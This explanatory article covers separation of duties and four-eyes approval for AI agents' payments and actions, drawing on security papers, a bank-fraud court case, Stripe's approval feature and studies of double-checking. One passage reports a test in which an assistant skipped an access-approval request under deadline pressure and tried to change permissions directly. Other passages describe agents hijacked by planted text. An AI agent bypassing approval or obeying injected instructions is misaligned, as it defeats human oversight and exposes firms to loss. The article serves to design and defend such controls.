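# Separation of duties and four-eyes approval for AI agent actions

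## The rule and what an agent does to it

Separation of duties divides a sensitive task so that no single party can complete it alone. Accountants often call it "segregation of duties", and the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) describes the aim as ensuring that "one individual does not control all critical stages of a process". Banks mostly use a form they call four-eyes approval or maker-checker, in which one person prepares an action and a different person approves it before it takes effect.

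Separation of duties developed as a rule for people. An AI agent is a language model that can carry out tasks using software tools, and firms have begun to let agents prepare transactions. A manager can request a payment in one sentence, and the agent fills in the form and, in some set-ups, also sends the money. Whether that manager may also approve the payment depends on whether the agent counts as a second party and on why the firm wanted a second party.

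### One payment, five jobs

Suppose a firm owes a printer $8,400 for brochures. An office manager requests the payment and attaches the invoice. A department head checks that the brochures came and that the price matches the order, then authorises the payment. A treasury clerk sends the money, and a bookkeeper enters it in the ledger. At the end of the month, a fifth person reconciles the books by comparing the ledger with the bank statement line by line and asking about any entry that appears in only one of them.

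When one person holds two of these jobs, both fraud and honest mistakes can go unnoticed. An office manager who also authorises payments can invent a printing company and bill the firm for brochures that never existed, and every later step will go through correctly. A treasury clerk who also keeps the ledger can send $8,400 to her own account and record it as printing. A bookkeeper who also reconciles the accounts can make a false entry and control the only comparison that would expose it. Someone who types 84,000 instead of 8,400 and then checks his own form may well read the number he meant to type.

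The rule is meant both to make fraud require collusion and to give a second person a chance to catch mistakes. That person has to be unwilling to join in a theft, but also has to know enough about brochures and prices, and look closely enough, to notice that something is wrong.

### The formal statements

David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney brought the rule into computer security in 1987, with *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*. Military designers worried mainly about secrets leaking, but Clark and Wilson argued that businesses worry more about their records being wrong. They described two defences: well-formed transactions, which let staff change data only through programs that keep the books consistent, and separation of duty. *Some Conundrums Concerning Separation of Duty* (Nash and Poland, 1990) explains that separation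 of duty gives a firm an indirect way to check that its records match the things they describe. A computer cannot normally check this, and a ledger can balance to the cent even if the goods it lists do not exist. The firm therefore splits the operation into parts and has a different person carry out each.

In Clark and Wilson's model, the system keeps a list of which users may run which programs on which data, and allows only the combinations on that list. The list itself must respect separation of duty, and anyone who can add an entry must not run the program it names.

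The modern official wording is looser. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), states the rule as control AC-5. An organisation must identify and document the duties that need separating and define access rights that support the separation, but it decides which duties those are. The accompanying discussion does specify that staff who administer access rights should not also administer audit functions. The stated purpose is to reduce abuse and malevolent activity by people acting without collusion. It omits honest error, which was half of the point for Clark and Wilson.

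NIST's catalogue lists four-eyes approval separately, as dual authorization, which requires two authorised individuals to approve a command before it runs. NIST suggests rotating the pairs to make collusion harder, and tells organisations to weigh the danger of waiting for a second person when public safety needs an immediate response.

### Fixed roles, or one payment at a time

A firm can separate duties by fixing roles, so that clerks only enter invoices, purchasing officers only verify them, and supervisors only authorise payment. Nash and Poland thought this was unlike the offices they knew, where a purchasing officer with nothing to do helps enter a backlog of invoices and a supervisor takes over a complicated verification, but an officer never verifies an invoice he entered. They therefore proposed that a user may carry out a transaction on an item if he has authority for that type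 of transaction and has carried out no other transaction on the same item. An office manager with authority to request and approve payments may then request the printer's payment and approve the caterer's, as long as somebody else requested the caterer's and somebody else approves the printer's.

Sandhu (1990), in *Separation of Duties in Computerized Information Systems*, showed how a computer could enforce such a rule by keeping a history of who performed each step on a payment voucher. Tom, a clerk, prepares the voucher, and Dick, a supervisor, approves it. If Tom then tries to issue the cheque, the system rejects the attempt and another clerk, Harry, has to issue it. Tom can still issue cheques on vouchers that other people prepared. Sandhu also wanted the check to cover related records, so that a supervisor who opened an account could not approve cheques for it. For the printer, the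 equivalent would be to bar whoever adds a new supplier to the firm's list from approving payments to that supplier.

Both papers describe what happens when the rule is too strict. Nash and Poland warn that if only one person with the right authority is in the office at lunchtime and the rules stop the work, staff will break them, for example by borrowing passwords. Their remedy is to let a colleague redo the earlier step in his own name, which frees the first person to approve. They compare this to crossing out a signature on a document and having someone else sign and take over the responsibility. This keeps the required number of names, but it provides a second judgement only if the colleague reads what he signs. A firm with an agent that will sign anything can easily get the extra name without the judgement.

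### An agent between the requester and the payment

When an agent is added to the example, the office manager writes "pay the printer's invoice", and the agent finds the invoice, reads the amount and bank details, fills in the payment and submits it. The office manager is the requester, the person whose instruction led the agent to propose the action. The approver is the party whose agreement allows the action to take effect.

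Sandhu's check compares names. If the agent has its own account, the system records that the agent prepared the payment and the office manager approved it. The check passes because the names differ, although only one person was involved. The wording of AC-5, which refers to dividing functions among "different individuals or roles", has the same gap, though this mattered little when a person filled every role.

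Letting the agent work under the office manager's login is no better, because the system records one name for both and cannot show which of them acted. *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, a Japanese news report from @IT, reports that NIST criticised this arrangement in an August 2026 blog post. According to the report, NIST said that shared credentials make it hard to establish who performed an operation, which is a legal as well as a technical problem in financial transactions and medical records. Separate accounts improve the record, but they do not supply the second person the rule requires.

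Sandhu anticipated a version of this problem. Even when a program decides whether to approve, he wanted separate programs for preparation, approval and issue, with no programmer able to modify all three. This moves the separation from running the software to writing it. Others had argued that separating the steps no longer had any benefit, and that one program could do all three provided its programmer did not also use it in production. Sandhu's answer is good for programs whose programmers fixed the decision in advance. But an agent chooses its steps as it works, partly based on text it has just read, such as the invoice, so restricting who writes the software gives much less control over any particular payment.

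An agent can also bypass an approval step without an attacker's involvement. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority*, Vivek Vuppala, who builds AI products for businesses, describes his team's test of an assistant that could file requests for access to company data. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was out and the deadline was the next day, the assistant skipped the request and within seconds tried to change the permission directly, though nobody had told it to. A single anecdote can't show how often agents do this, but this one happened under ordinary work pressure.

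### Three rules, and the threats they meet

Under the least demanding rule, neither the agent nor anything it controls may give a required approval for the agent's own actions. This guards against a faulty agent, such as one that reads 8,400 as 84,000 or is as eager as Vuppala's assistant. But if the rule exists only as an instruction to the agent, it holds only while the agent follows its instructions, which a hijacked agent doesn't do. An outsider may have planted text in a document that the agent then treats as an order, using the firm's privileges on the outsider's behalf. Security engineers call the general pattern a confused deputy.

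Channel separation addresses that weakness by requiring approval to arrive by a route the agent cannot use, though one person may still both request and approve. Vuppala writes, "If the agent can click its own approve button, the record means nothing." For risky actions, he wants something the agent cannot produce, such as a tap on a passkey, which is a cryptographic key that the person unlocks on their own device. A hijacked agent can then propose a payment to a thief but cannot approve it.

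The separate channel also needs binding, which ties an approval to one exact action so that any change to the action voids it. Without binding, a yes to $8,400 for the printer might cover a different sum or payee. Financial firms used binding long before agents. Nash and Poland describe the RGL250, a hand-held device of which several thousand were in use by 1990. A clerk typed in a payment instruction, and two officers from separate teams checked the details on the screen. The device calculated an eight-digit code from the instruction only after both officers had confirmed it. The recipient could generate the code independently, and a changed amount would give a different code. The clerk did not log in, because the officers were responsible for the accuracy of the entry. An agent could probably have taken the clerk's place without weakening the scheme much.

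Person separation, the strictest of the rules, requires the requester and approver to be two different people. GitHub applies it to code written by its Copilot agent. It is the only rule that helps against a dishonest requester, since an office manager who has made up a printing company can approve his agent's payment to it however secure his device is. It is also the main protection against a requester who wrongly believes that the brochures arrived. Person separation still needs a separate approval channel, because if the agent can give the department head's approval for her, the log will show an approval she never gave.

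A button marked "Approve" hides the difference between confirmation and approval. Confirmation is the requester's statement that the proposed action is what he or she meant. It adds no second person's judgement. If an office manager asks an agent to pay $8,400 and the screen shows $84,000, confirmation lets him catch the error. He will also catch a hijacked agent's payment to a stranger, because he never asked for it, provided that the screen shows the actual payment and not the agent's description of it. But if the screen shows the right sum for brochures that never arrived, he will confirm it because it is the payment he meant to make. A firm that treats his confirmation as approval is letting him approve his own request.

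Vuppala's proposed design separates requesting access from approving it. A hypothetical employee, Emily, asks the agent for permission to view a dashboard. She confirms the exact request, which authorises the agent only to submit that one request. Her access changes only after a designated approver has signed off, and the service that makes the change takes the details from the approved record, not from the agent. The service also rechecks that Emily is eligible and that the approver has authority over the dashboard. Vuppala includes tests to run before release but reports no results from using the design.

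Official guidance has not gone as far. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises ten tenets that NIST staff and a co-author published on 27 October 2026. The tenets call for treating each agent as an accountable identity distinct from the people it works for, separating what an agent may do from what it decides to try, and involving humans when the stakes rise. They leave open whether the requester may be one of those humans.

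In a single-user deployment, no second person is available to approve the agent's actions, so person separation is impossible. That leaves channel separation and compensating controls (substitute safeguards such as later review or a spending limit).

### What a second check is worth

For mistakes, as opposed to theft, a little arithmetic helps. Let p be the share of proposed payments that contain an error. Let c be the share of those errors that the checker shares, meaning that he has the same thing wrong and will pass them every time. Of the errors he does not share, he detects a fraction d. The share of payments that go out wrong is then

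p[c + (1 − c)(1 − d)]

The c inside the bracket stands for the shared errors, all of which get through, and the product after it stands for the errors the checker could have seen but missed.

Suppose p = 2% and d = 80%, which are illustrative values, not measurements. Of 10,000 payments, 200 are wrong. If the checker shares none of the errors (c = 0), he catches 160 and misses 40, leaving a residual error rate of 0.4%. If he shares half of them (c = 0.5), those 100 get through and he misses 20 of the other 100. That leaves 120 bad payments, or 1.2%, which is three times as many even though he is equally attentive.

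Greater attention alone cannot fix this. With c at 0.5, a checker who detected every error he could see would still leave a residual of 1%, whereas cutting c to 0.25 and leaving d at 80% lowers it to 0.8%. Finding a checker who makes different mistakes can therefore reduce the residual more than finding a more attentive one. Often that means using different evidence. A department head who reads the same forged invoice as the office manager will share his error, but one who rings the printer on a number already in the files probably will not. NIST's catalogue has a similar requirement for software that screens files passing between security domains. Independent filters must use different code, such as image filters built on different vendors' libraries.

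The value of c also depends on who made the mistake. If the agent misread an amount, c is near zero because the requester knows what he meant, so his own confirmation is a good check. But c is near one for a requester who has his facts wrong, and his confirmation barely reduces the 2%.

The value of d can also change. According to @IT, NIST's August post warns that people who face frequent approval prompts may begin to allow them by reflex, much as people do with repeated login prompts on their phones. If d fell to 20%, a checker who shared none of the errors would let 1.6% through, more than the attentive checker who shared half of them. The post describes an alternative in which people approve a bounded range of actions in advance, called a "flight plan", and the agent has to stay inside it. The formula also treats p as fixed, though a requester who knows that somebody will check his work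 may take less care over it.

An average detection rate overstates the protection against theft, because a dishonest requester will choose the payment and the moment that the approver is least likely to question. Separation of duties still forces him to recruit or deceive the approver. An outside thief who has stolen a login faces the same obstacle, unless that login can both create and release a transfer.

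## A small firm that declined dual control: Choice Escrow v. BancorpSouth

Choice Escrow and Land Title, a Missouri company, held property buyers' money until their purchases closed. One login was enough to both create and release a bank transfer, and on March 17, 2010 a thief used an employee's login to send $440,000 from the company's trust account to Cyprus. Choice sued its bank, BancorpSouth, and lost, largely because it had twice declined four-eyes approval, which the bank called dual control. Judge Wollman wrote the opinion for the US Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit in *Choice Escrow and Land Title, LLC v. BancorpSouth Bank* (2014).

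### How the money left

Choice opened the account in 2009 and sent its wires through the bank's website, InView. The bank offered four protections. Each user had a separate name and password, and a program called PassMark checked that the login came from a familiar computer. Customers could also cap the amount they sent in a day, but Choice declined to. The fourth protection was dual control, under which a new payment order waited in a queue until a second user logged in and approved it.

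A customer that didn't want dual control had to sign a waiver, and Choice signed one on May 6, 2009. *Choice Escrow and Land Title, LLC v. BancorpSouth Bank* (Maughmer, 2013), the trial court's ruling, quoted the waiver at length. In it, Choice accepted that anyone who obtained one user's ID and password could wire its funds to any other financial institution, adding, "We understand that this can occur if our password is stolen." Choice also acknowledged that it would probably be unable to recover the money. On the same day, it gave two employees, Cara Thulin and Brooke Black, the power to enter, approve and release wires.

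That November, an underwriter warned Choice about thieves who used a virus to collect passwords and then wired money abroad. Jim Payne, Choice's director of business development, asked BancorpSouth whether it could limit foreign wires. Ashley Kester of the bank replied that it couldn't block only foreign wires and recommended dual control, because a hacker with one user's details then couldn't send anything. Payne at first thought this sounded like a good precaution, but he turned it down half an hour after Kester explained that every wire would need two people. His colleague Paige Payne was often alone in the office, he wrote, and "that would be really tough unless we all shared pass words." Nash and Poland had predicted this workaround for offices where requiring two people would stop work.

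An employee later fell for a phishing email, and a virus infected the employee's computer. The virus gave the thief a password and let him imitate that computer, so he passed both remaining checks. The order arrived under Black's login around noon. A bank employee released it at 12:54 p.m., and the bank's system faxed a receipt to Choice within the minute. Somebody moved the fax to a shipping table, where Paige Payne found it the next morning. By then the money was gone, and the bank tried and failed to recover it through the FBI, the State Department and the US embassy in Cyprus.

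### When the customer bears the loss

Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that US states enact as their own, governs wire transfers between banks and business customers. By default, the bank bears the loss from an unauthorised order. It can shift that loss to the customer by proving that the customer authorised the order or is bound by it under the law of agency. This seldom works, because a bank usually can't tell who entered the order.

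The other way for the bank to shift the loss to the customer depends on a security procedure that both have agreed to use. The procedure must be commercially reasonable, and the bank must prove that it accepted the order in good faith and followed both the procedure and the customer's written instructions. The order then counts as the customer's own, even though a thief sent it. The customer can still avoid the loss by proving that the thief did not get in through its staff, its systems or information under its control. Whether the customer was careless makes no difference. Choice didn't try this argument, and Maughmer thought the thief had evidently hacked Black's computer.

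"Commercially reasonable" is a question of law, so a judge decides it. The judge considers:

- what the customer told the bank it wanted;
- what the bank knew about the customer, including the size, type and frequency of its usual payments;
- which other procedures the bank offered;
- what similar banks and customers generally use.

The procedure has to be reasonable for this customer and this bank, but it does not have to be the best available. According to the official commentary, the drafters wanted banks to take precautions without becoming "insurers against fraud".

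The law deems a procedure chosen by the customer commercially reasonable, even if it would have failed that test on its own merits, when two conditions are met. The bank must have offered a procedure that was commercially reasonable for that particular customer, and the customer must have refused it. The customer must also have agreed in writing to be bound by any order the bank accepts under the chosen procedure. The 2025 text of Minnesota Statutes' *Authorized and Verified Payment Orders* keeps this rule, with a 2024 amendment that accepts agreement "in a record". The statute also generally stops banks and customers from changing these rights by contract, so a bank can't get the same result by adding a line to its terms and conditions.

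BancorpSouth's defense depended on its having offered dual control. Its passwords and device checks followed 2005 guidance from a council of US bank regulators, which recommended combining different kinds of evidence, such as something the user knows and something the user has. But by 2009 criminals had software that could imitate both, and Wollman accepted that the two checks alone may have been inadequate by the time of the theft. The court therefore judged the bank on everything it had offered, including the dual control that Choice had refused. ECLR's *Choice Escrow and Land Title, LLC v. BancorpSouth Bank* (2014), a law-report note, contrasts the result with *Patco*, a 2012 case in which another federal appeals court found a bank's procedures commercially unreasonable and sided with the customer.

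Choice also argued that someone at the bank should have checked each order for anything odd. The thief had written "invoice:equipment" in the memo line, which made little sense for an escrow company. But the bank had about 400,000 checking customers, and Choice's own wires followed no pattern, with some exceeding $400,000. A bank employee did handle the order before the money left, but that employee's job was only to route orders and did not include checking whether Choice meant to send them. The court held that the bank had acted in good faith.

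### What the second user would have added

Wollman gave two reasons why dual control would have worked. The first was that only one in every few thousand recipients of a malicious email clicks on it, so two employees of the same firm would rarely both fall for the same scam. At a rate of one in 3,000, the chance of both clicking would be one in nine million if the two were independent, but it is surely higher for colleagues who get the same emails and may use the same network. Sharing passwords would remove the benefit entirely. The second and stronger reason was that a thief with only one login would have left an order waiting in the queue that nobody at Choice could explain. Experts for both sides agreed that dual control would probably have prevented the fraud.

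Channel separation, however, would probably have been enough to prevent this theft without a second person. If the bank had rung Black before releasing the order, she would have rejected it, because she had never asked for it. The thief controlled her computer and her password, but not her phone. Article 4A lists callbacks among the possible security procedures. BancorpSouth's dual control combined a second person with a second set of credentials, and in this case the credentials would have provided most of the protection. An AI agent with its own login on Black's computer might have satisfied a check that compares names, but the same virus could have exposed that login too.

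### The small-office argument

Choice maintained that dual control was not commercially reasonable for an office as small as its own. Wollman first pointed out that Paige Payne was not an authorised InView user, so when she was alone in the office she couldn't send a wire with or without dual control. Jim Payne may instead have meant Thulin or Black in his email, but both worked full time and were usually there during business hours.

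The two users also did not have to be present together, since one could enter an order in the morning and the other could approve it in the afternoon. Choice generally knew its closing dates in advance and had not claimed that it needed to send money at a moment's notice. If it sometimes needed to send payments faster, it could have authorised a third employee. The court concluded that Choice had knowingly taken the riskier option when the safer one was fairly easy to adopt.

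This reasoning is convincing for Choice, but it depends on the firm having had two full-time users. A firm with only one employee could argue that dual control was never reasonable for it. Its refusal would then not automatically make the weaker procedure reasonable. The bank would have to defend that procedure on its merits, and Wollman had doubts about passwords and device checks in 2010. The opinion doesn't decide such a case, but it suggests that a waiver is riskiest for a firm that could have used dual control with some inconvenience.

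For a firm of that kind, the main drawback of requiring a second approval is delay. Thulin and Black sent more than 250 wires in the ten months before the theft, or about one every working day. If each second approval had cost an illustrative $20 in staff time and waiting, the total would have been roughly $5,000. Spending that to prevent a $440,000 theft would have been worthwhile if the chance of such a theft over the ten months was above about 1.1%. But a single missed closing could cost far more than $20, and Choice had no good way to know the chance of a theft.

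Choice's decision to waive dual control exposed it to BancorpSouth's legal fees as well as the loss of the stolen money. The bank claimed the fees under a clause in which Choice had agreed to cover them. The trial court dismissed that claim, but the Eighth Circuit revived it.

### Compensating controls

Auditors allow small companies more flexibility. COSO's *Internal Control over Financial Reporting* (2006), guidance for smaller public companies from a committee of US accounting and finance bodies, accepts that some have too few staff to separate every duty. It describes segregation of duties as "not an end in itself" and suggests four compensating controls. Managers can read reports of detailed transactions regularly, check the supporting documents for selected transactions, count stock and equipment and compare the totals with the records, and review reconciliations or do them independently.

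PCAOB's *An Audit of Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2009), staff guidance from the US regulator of public-company audits, adds the option of using outsiders. A consultant or temporary employee can take over one of the conflicting duties, or an outside firm can run the whole payroll. The guidance is not binding, and the auditor still has to judge whether the substitute achieves what separation would have.

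One of its examples concerns a supplier of office furnishings where the same person looks after a locked storeroom and keeps its inventory record. That person could take components and alter the record to match. The purchasing manager therefore makes spot-checks, comparing the stock with both the inventory record and the general ledger, and the company counts everything at year end. The arrangement works because the storeroom keeper can't change the general ledger. Similarly, an agent's log is useful for later review only if the agent can't edit it.

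None of this would have prevented Choice's $440,000 loss. The guidance is meant to keep financial statements reliable, and a theft has little effect on their reliability if the bookkeeper discovers it and records the loss. Most of the suggested controls also work only after the event. Choice already had one of these, the faxed receipt, which led to the discovery of the theft within a day, but by then the money could not be recovered. The preventive substitute was a daily limit, but a firm that sometimes sends more than $400,000 in a single wire can't set a low limit without blocking its own payments.

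COSO's controls also depend on a manager being free to review someone else's work, so they mostly move the second person's check to later in the process. The guidance recognises that this is difficult when a founder runs everything, because the founder knows the business well enough to notice a strange figure in a report but can also override the procedures that apply to everyone else.

### Stripe's two-party approvals

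Businesses that use Stripe, an online payments company, can set up something close to BancorpSouth's dual control. Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals* explains that an administrator selects a type of action, such as refunds above a certain amount, and names the reviewers. Stripe then holds each matching request until a reviewer approves it. Users can't approve their own requests, and unapproved requests expire after 14 days. Reviewers can respond from a phone, which removes much of the inconvenience that worried Jim Payne. After approval, Stripe carries out the stored request itself, so the requester doesn't have to resubmit it and has less opportunity to change it.

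The rule does apply to some requests made by software. A program identifies itself to Stripe with an API key, a secret string of characters. When creating a key, the account holder can tag it as belonging to an AI agent. Default rules then require approval before the agent can issue refunds, cancel subscriptions, convert currency or send money out of the account. If the agent tries one of these actions, Stripe returns an error and files an approval request.

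Coverage of other software is less clear. Administrators can apply a rule to team members or to agent-tagged keys, but the documentation mentions no such option for ordinary keys. Stripe's *API keys* presents the automatic approval rules as the difference between agent-tagged keys and other keys with restricted permissions. An agent using an untagged key therefore probably lacks the default protection, although Stripe does not say so outright. So the safeguard depends on the account holder labelling the key correctly, and on the administrators, who can edit or delete the rules. Stripe logs those changes, but a business cannot require approval for them. Clark and Wilson would not have let anyone who makes the payments also change the rules.

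Stripe lets the only team member on an account require two-party approval for an agent's actions, but not for their own, because nobody else could approve those. Stripe's reason is that "an agent API key is an independent actor from the administrator of the account." The owner can therefore tell an agent to refund a customer and then approve the refund. Stripe calls this two-party approval, but with a single user it provides channel separation at most, and only if the agent cannot use the owner's login.

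This still helps against the dangers Stripe names (agent mistakes, unexpected behaviour and hallucinations) because the owner knows what he or she asked for. The approval step could also stop a thief who had stolen only the agent's key. The owner has a financial reason to want that protection, because under a Stripe notice updated on August 14, 2026, the customer bears losses from a compromised key.

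Larger businesses may have the same gap without noticing it. In Stripe's instructions, the reviewer is compared with the requester, and when an agent makes the request, the requester is the key. The instructions describe no step that traces the request to the employee who instructed the agent. If that employee is also a designated reviewer, they can apparently approve a refund to a friend that would have needed a colleague's agreement if they had requested it by hand.

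## Does a second person help? Tests on people

Wollman's view that a second user would have stopped the theft from Choice Escrow was a judgement about one office, but researchers have measured more directly what a second person adds. Economists have tested whether a second person makes wrongdoing harder by offering volunteers bribes in laboratory games. Hospital researchers have followed nurses who check each other's medicines to see whether the second nurse catches honest mistakes. In both settings the second person often added little, and in one experiment pairs of officials completed corrupt deals almost twice as often as single officials did.

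### Bribing one official or two

Abbink, Irlenbusch and Renner (1999) devised a game with two players, a briber and a public official. The briber can send the official money, and the official can return the favour at other people's expense. No court enforces a bribe, so each player has to trust the other. Over repeated rounds, many pairs built that trust, and the harm to others had no apparent effect on how they played.

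*Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) adapted the game to compare one official with two. The 192 participants in Munich played ten rounds with the same partners, under instructions that never mentioned bribery. In each round the briber could send up to 12 points, which the experimenter tripled. An official who accepted could keep the points and do nothing, or spend 4 points to deliver the favour. The favour gave the briber 16 points and took 24 from the public. Other participants played the part of the public in most sessions, and a donation to Doctors without Borders did so in two.

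A purely selfish official would never spend the 4 points, and a briber who foresaw this would send nothing. People sent bribes anyway. Single officials completed the corrupt deal 25% of the time, while pairs completed it 47% of the time when each official received the whole bribe and 42% when they split it.

This happened even though either official could veto the deal. They first chose separately. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choices and chose again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for a minute. The deal failed unless both then agreed to the corrupt option. If the officials had decided independently, each with a 25% chance of going along, both would have done so only about 6% of the time.

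Many officials who first refused a deal later gave up their veto. In the whole-bribe version, the officials' first choices differed in 51 of 160 deals, and 37 of those went through. When officials split the bribe, their first choices differed in 93 of 240 deals, and 49 of those went through. If a first refusal had been final, about 24% of the whole-bribe deals would have succeeded, almost the same rate as for a single official. This estimate is rough because the officials knew they could reconsider and some had already talked in earlier rounds.

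Schikora also classified the 132 statements in the officials' messages. More than half were about how to earn more from the briber. Some of these were arguments for refusing, but only so that the briber would pay more next time. About 12% mentioned the harm to others, mostly alongside an argument about profit. His explanation is that two people are better than one at working out what is profitable, and that they tend to settle on the more profitable option when they discuss it.

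Both officials in the experiment gained from the same bribe, so it does not show how an approver with nothing to gain would behave. The officials also stayed together for ten rounds, without the rotation that NIST suggests, and faced no risk of discovery beyond the fixed cost of 4 points. When Abbink and colleagues added a small chance that a corrupt pair would have to leave without pay, bribery fell significantly. An employee who proposes a theft to a colleague also risks being reported by that colleague, and Schikora's game did not include that risk.

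Whether the two officials can talk may matter as much as how many there are. *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle* (Horten, 2018), a student seminar paper from the University of Passau, compared pairs of officials who could chat with pairs who couldn't, in a bribery game with 177 participants. Individual officials accepted about half the bribes (50% without chat, 52% with it). Without chat, both officials in a pair accepted the same bribe 25% of the time, as expected if each decided independently. Chat led them to accept the same bribes more often, raising that figure to 41%.

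This neat result rests on weak data. Horten paid participants in snacks, and the harm to society was the experimenter tearing up a blank sheet of paper. The significance test also treated every bribe as a separate observation, though the same officials decided on several bribes, so the finding is less certain than it looks.

In *Do two bribe less than one?*, Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019) added a second briber rather than a second official, and both bribers had to agree before the official received any money. They found no effect in a single round but fewer bribes when the players repeated the game. Horten points out that these bribers could not communicate. Schikora's officials could communicate, as could the groups of three in a 2015 experiment by Frank and colleagues in China and Germany. That experiment also found no reduction in corruption. Communication would explain this pattern,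 but so might other differences between the experiments, including which side of the deal the second person was on.

For an agent's payment, the bribery experiments are mainly relevant to collusion. The office manager with the invented printing company might offer the department head a share of the money. Having to make that offer may deter him, but once he makes it, her power to refuse is weak protection if they can talk privately and both would profit. The experiments did not test whether an honest department head would notice that the brochures never came.

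### Two nurses and one dose

Hospitals provide better evidence on honest mistakes. Many require a second nurse to check a medicine before the first gives it to a patient, and most of the argument is about how the second nurse should do it. *Double checking the administration of medicines* (Alsulami, Conroy and Choonara) defines an independent check as one in which the second nurse works through the steps separately, for example by calculating a dose without knowing the first nurse's answer. In a primed check, the first nurse gives away something about what the second should find. *Double-checking in the safe administration of medicines* (Halligan, Shamsan and Wilson, 2026) reports a survey of medication safety officers in English hospitals. One officer contrasted asking "what is this?" with asking "can you check this morphine?", which a colleague can answer without really reading the label.

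In 2016, researchers at a children's hospital in Sydney followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. Trained observers recorded each dose and how the nurses checked it. A reviewer who did not know whether the dose had been double-checked then compared it with the child's chart. Hospital policy required an independent check for 3,563 of the doses and explained in detail how to do one. The nurses checked 36 of these doses (1%) independently. For 92.5%, they did a "primed" check, in which one nurse gave the other information that could influence the result. The rest had an incomplete check or none.

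The primed checks made little difference. Where policy required a check, the researchers counted 72 errors per 100 doses with one and 71 per 100 without. These rates are high partly because the researchers counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, except in timing. After they adjusted for differences between the nurses, patients and wards, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a check, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher. A modest benefit remains possible, and with only 231 unchecked doses for comparison, the study could easily have missed it. The observers saw only 43 independent checks in the whole study, too few to show whether they work.

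Nurses had better results when they chose to check. Double-checking was optional for 1,577 doses, and nurses did it for 416 of them. The researchers counted 29 errors per 100 doses with a check and 37 without, and the adjusted odds of an error were 29% lower with a check. Almost all of these checks were primed too, so priming can't be the whole reason the required checks did so badly. Perhaps nurses look harder when they have a reason to ask for help. But the study was observational, so the difference may partly reflect the circumstances in which nurses chose to check. For example, they were more likely to check when they weren't doing two things at once. The researchers adjusted for that, but they couldn't adjust for circumstances they hadn't recorded.

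Other studies haven't settled whether a second person helps. Halligan and colleagues summarise a 2020 systematic review of 13 studies, only three of them good quality. One of those three linked double-checking to fewer errors, another found no link, and the third measured only whether nurses followed the policy. Halligan and colleagues also cite a review of checking in the chemical and aviation industries, which reported no improvement in error detection when two people took part. According to *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units*, most studies in the 2020 review that compared single with double checks did not define independent checking or examine how closely nurses followed it. Their disappointing results may therefore be weak evidence about double-checking that is carried out as intended.

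The Sydney researchers describe a trial that randomly assigned 43 pairs of emergency and intensive-care nurses to single-check or double-check in a simulation with planted errors. Random assignment meant that the results didn't depend on who chose to check. Seven of the 21 double-checking pairs detected errors, compared with two of the 22 single-checking pairs. This is the best evidence here in favour of a second check, though two thirds of the double-checking pairs missed the errors. In some pairs, the second nurse wrongly reassured a colleague who had raised a concern.

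A check can cover the right step and still miss the error. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* reports 29 errors that nurses could still have corrected at the double-check, all of which reached the simulated patient. In 14 of these, the nurses had checked the step containing the error and passed it.

### Why two people miss the same mistake

Priming leads the checker to make the same errors as the first person. The residual-error formula calls the share of such errors c. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, describes primed checks as tending to confirm what the first nurse expected. A second problem is diffusion of responsibility, in which each person takes less care because the other is also responsible. One safety officer told Halligan and colleagues that each nurse relies more on the other's check than on their own. Nurses in earlier research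 said that a second check reassured them because it lightened their responsibility, but the same relief could make both nurses less careful. Repetition adds to the problem, because a task that people perform many times a day becomes automatic.

The Sydney hospital required independent checks, but staff checked independently only 1% of the time. English hospitals' policies are often vaguer. Halligan and colleagues examined the policies of 82 hospital trusts and found that 63% called for independent checks, but only 26% explained how to carry out a double-check or why independence mattered. Of the 48 safety officers who answered their survey, 4% thought that staff always followed the policy.

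Lack of time is part of the explanation. In Sydney, each check took the second nurse an average of 6.4 minutes, and Halligan and colleagues estimated that the checks cost that 340-bed hospital about £1.3 million a year. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, based on observation of children's wards, describes primed checking as a way to satisfy a rule that two nurses must sign for each medicine. One nurse saw no reason to repeat the whole process for a dose that had not changed in three shifts. The result is similar to Nash and Poland's case of a colleague who signs without reading, except that here both people are present and neither is trying to evade the rule.

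Double-checking fewer things may help. An Italian survey of newborn units, *Medical error in neonatal units*, found that double-checking the preparation of only the most error-prone drugs detected errors more effectively than double-checking all of them. However, the units reported their own errors, so higher counts may reflect closer looking rather than more errors.

English hospitals double-check controlled drugs such as opioids partly to stop staff from stealing them. The error studies did not measure theft, so they do not show whether a second signature helps prevent it.

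### Reading the agent's own account

An approver who relies on an agent's summary is making a primed check. When the department head reads "Pay the printer $8,400, invoice matched to order", she starts with the payee, the amount and the impression that someone has already compared the documents. The summary would read the same if the agent had matched the invoice to the wrong order. She may also check less carefully because she assumes the agent was thorough, as a nurse may when relying on a colleague.

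The department head could make her check more independent by following the sequence that *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* recommends, in which the second nurse compares the prepared dose with the original order before looking at the first nurse's verification. She would open the purchase order and the delivery note, work out whom the firm owes and how much, and then look at the payment, leaving the agent's explanation until last. She would have to find those documents herself, in records the agent can't edit, because an agent that has misinterpreted the purchase may also attach the wrong evidence.

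The requester's confirmation is independent only if he already knew the right amount. If he wrote "pay the printer's invoice" without looking at the invoice, he learns the amount from the agent, so his confirmation is primed too.

None of these experiments or hospital studies involved an AI agent, so any estimate of how often approvers would miss an agent's mistakes is still a guess. People may trust software more or less than they trust a colleague, and an agent's errors may be easier or harder to spot than a nurse's. Still, the hospital figures suggest that a firm should not count an approval as a second judgement just because a second person clicked the button. They also suggest that checking every payment independently would be slow and that staff probably wouldn't keep it up, so a firm would do better to reserve independent checks for large or unusual payments and give the approver enough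 time to do them properly.

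## Laws that require two people: the EU AI Act and German banking rules

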